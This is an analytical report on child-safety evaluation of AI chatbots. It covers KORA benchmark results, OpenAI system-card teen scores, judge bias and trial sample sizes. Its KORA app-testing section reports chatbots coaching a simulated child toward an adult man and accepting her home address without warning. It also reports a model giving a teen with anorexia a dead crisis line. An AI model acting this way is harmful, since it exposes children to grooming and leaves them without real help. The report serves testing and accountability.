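Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from spring 2026 for models from nine companies across 25 risk categories (KORA now has 26). The average model failed nearly half the scenarios. Anthropic's median score was 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%. The models did best on bias and hate, and worst on the subjects that matter most for tutors and companions, scoring 14% on cognitive atrophy, 16% on academic dishonesty, 27% on parasocial attachment (a one-sided bond with the chatbot) and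 28% on mental health.

KORA tested each model twice, once without instructions and once with a prompt stating the child's age range. Every model did better when told the age range, by 26 points on average. A teen whom a company mistakes for an adult therefore probably gets less careful replies as well as fewer protective settings. The gain was only 14 points for psychological and emotional safety, so knowing the user's age doesn't solve the problems of companionship.

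The models that most often suggested a parent, teacher or other trusted adult also scored highest, and the frequency of these suggestions accounted for 77% of the variation in scores between models. This link may be partly circular if the judge treats a mention of an adult as a sign of safety. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, replies to crisis prompts more often urged telling an adult but less often named a hotline. Scores on a benchmark that rewarded only mentions of adults would have risen.

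Machine judges have mixed reliability and possible systematic biases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score*. Running more conversations doesn't remove a bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. A benchmark's makers can check for bias by having clinicians grade a random sample of the conversations and publishing how often the clinicians agree with the judge.

The basic benchmark also tests a model rather than a product, so it leaves out features such as content filters, parental controls and the routing of users by age, as Herlin notes in *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*. An overall score can also mislead. In an example from the same article, an app called MyDD.ai scored 88.3% overall but 61.9% on risks to a child's development, such as giving answers when it should guide the child.

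KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* addresses part of this gap. The simulated child used 11 real apps through their ordinary screens, on default settings, and KORA also checked 22 features of each product, such as its sign-up and privacy policy. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. Seven apps coached the child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted the child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, so an audit of settings alone would have overstated their safety.

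Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that has been disconnected since 2023. A test that checks only whether a reply contains a hotline would pass that reply, so testers also need to call the numbers.

KORA tested each app with only four conversations per risk. An app that fails half the time on grooming would still pass all four about one time in 16, so an app's total score is more reliable than its score on any one risk. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one, that it tested only in American English, and that short chats miss a bond that builds over weeks.

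Another benchmark, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), tests whether a chatbot adapts when a question only hints that the user is a child. It compares these questions with ones that contain no sign of the user's age, for ages 7 to 11. This is useful for families who share an account and for children too young to have their own.

### Scores in system cards

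A system card is a company's report on the tests it ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, was the company's first system card to include evaluations for users under 18. The table shows the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules for teens, for the new model and for the one ChatGPT used in June.

| Category | June model (GPT-5.5 Instant) | August model (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
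|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations and tested the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the 80.8% doesn't mean that one in five ordinary replies about eating disorders is unsafe. The scores are best for comparing two models on the same conversations, but even that comparison is unclear. The card reports no statistically significant differences between the new and old models. If the two eating-disorder scores came from separate sets of conversations, a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would be significant with only about 50 in each. Either the test is very small or the card is wrong that no differences are significant, and it doesn't give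 the number of conversations.

The scores also depend on OpenAI's definition of a bad reply. OpenAI counts a reply as a success if it contains nothing the rules forbid, so a harmless reply that never mentions a hotline could pass. Common Sense Media found plenty of friend-like talk in a product whose model scored above 90% on emotional reliance.

The same card includes longer conversations in which software plays a persistent user of no stated age. The share of messages that followed the rules on self-harm fell from 96.7% in June to 90.1% in August, roughly tripling the rate of violations. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users, and it is investigating the difference. The simulated users may be a harsher test than real ones, or the live comparison may not have been sensitive enough to detect rare failures.

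OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teen categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. This time OpenAI tested with its under-18 protections switched on, which is closer to what teens encounter, so the scores in the two models' system cards don't form a single trend.

### Company records and randomised trials

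Only the company can count how many parents link an account, how long the links last and which settings parents change. These records measure use better than any survey, but they are a poor guide to whether linking helps, because parents who link accounts differ from those who don't. If linked teens chat less at midnight, the link may be the cause, or their parents may also take their phones away at bedtime.

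The records also leave out children whom the company doesn't know about, such as under-13s who use a parent's account. They list a teen with a false birth date as an adult, and they don't show what a teen does after moving to another app at ten o'clock.

A randomised trial can show whether a feature causes a benefit. The Chilean trial of messages to parents is a good model because it combined random assignment with the internet provider's own logs. Companies already have most of what they need to run such trials. While a tester was posing as a teen in a psychotic crisis, ChatGPT asked which of two replies from a new version they preferred. The timing was indefensible, but the question shows that OpenAI already compares versions on teen accounts.

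Trials are much worse at measuring rare harms. If one teen in 1,000 had an acute crisis during a trial and alerts prevented half of these crises, detecting the effect would take about 47,000 teens in each group, even if every family had linked accounts. The trial would also have to withhold alerts from half of the teens, which no ethics board should allow. Alerts have to be tested on whether they work as intended, using staged crises and careful review of real ones. Trials are better suited to testing bedtimes, tutoring and weekly reports.

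### How many families a trial needs

The number of families depends on the size of the effect, and the effects in mediation surveys are small. A correlation of 0.06 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations between two equal groups. For the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of families in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With an effect of 0.12, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.0144, or about 1,100 families in each group.

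If the company offers the feature to everyone in one group but only one family in ten uses it, and it has no effect on the rest, the average effect across the group falls from 0.12 to 0.012. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial needs a hundred times as many families, or about 109,000 in each group.

Comparing only the families who used the feature with the control group would bring back the difference between keen parents and everyone else, which random assignment was meant to remove. It is better to recruit parents who have already linked accounts and randomly give half of them the new feature. Nearly everyone in the treatment group then has it, so 1,100 per group is enough again, although the result applies only to families who link accounts. For a default protection such as an overnight closure, the company can randomise the default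 itself, so that use is high from the start.

Measuring the outcome before the trial also reduces the sample needed. If teens' sleep at the start correlates at 0.7 with their sleep at the end, adjusting for it roughly halves the sample, to about 560 per group. But if 40% of families drop out, the company has to recruit about 930 per group to finish with 560.

### Errors that recur

Many studies rely only on parents' reports. Parents who have just received a new control want to believe it works, and they can't report worries their child never mentioned. The Chilean researchers reached only 5,001 parents for their final interview, but had the provider's daily records for the whole sample of 7,707. For sleep and confiding, researchers should ask both the child and the parent, and not share either one's answers with the other.

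The product may also change during a study. On KORA, GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, lost some of that gain. If the model changes during a before-and-after study, researchers may attribute the resulting improvement or decline to a parental control. A randomised trial avoids this if both groups get the new model on the same day. Researchers should still record the version and rerun a fixed set of prompts every week to detect changes the company hasn't announced.

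Studying volunteers introduces a different error. Parents who sign up for a study of supervision often supervise closely already, so a new control may add little for them. They may also use it more skilfully than other parents would, which would exaggerate its benefit. The Chilean sample came from about 32,000 families with the free internet connection. The researchers compared it with a broader group of those families and found no large differences in recorded characteristics. A company could compare its volunteers with other families by account age, hours of use and whether a parent has linked an account.

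Measuring only time spent can make a failure look like a success. A tutor that hands over answers shortens homework, so it would do well in a study that counts only minutes. A bedtime limit that sends teens to another app would also look effective if the company checked only its own logs.

### Figures that companies would have to publish

In August, Torney and Radesky asked how many accounts parents and teens had linked, how long alerts take to arrive, how often the system fails to send one, and how well OpenAI detects teens who are logged out or gave a false age. The table lists what outsiders would need to check other common claims.

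| Claim | Figures that would let outsiders check it |
|---|---|
| Parents hear about danger | Alerts sent, the share that reviewers judged correct, typical and slowest delivery times, and misses in staged tests |
| Parents have control | All teen accounts, those ever linked, those still linked after 90 days, and how often parents change each setting |
| Teens get teen protections | Share of minors of known age whom the software takes for adults, by year of age, and share of adults it takes for minors |
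| The model follows the rules for teens | Number of test conversations, grading instructions, agreement with clinicians, model version, and which safeguards were on |
| The tutor helps students learn | Trial design, number of students, dropouts, scores without help, and how often students choose the answer |

OpenAI promised at the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to measure and publish what it learns, and the new system-card scores are a start. The same announcement mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but gives no figures. Without the size of the gain, the length of the study and the kind of test, outsiders can't tell whether students learned more or only did better while practising.

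Every percentage should be reported with its denominator, as Instagram's break reminders showed. According to The New Indian Express' *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026), Adam Mosseri admitted in court that he had promoted the app's safety tools without disclosing how little teens used them.

Companies can publish every count in the table without publishing any conversations. Herlin also asks them to share anonymised usage data so that researchers can study what children ask and when distress appears. That would let researchers answer questions they can't answer from counts, but removing names doesn't make a chat anonymous. Lena's account of the birthday trip would identify her and Sofia to anyone in their class. Companies could publish the counts now and let independent researchers study conversations on the companies' secure systems, with the families' consent.
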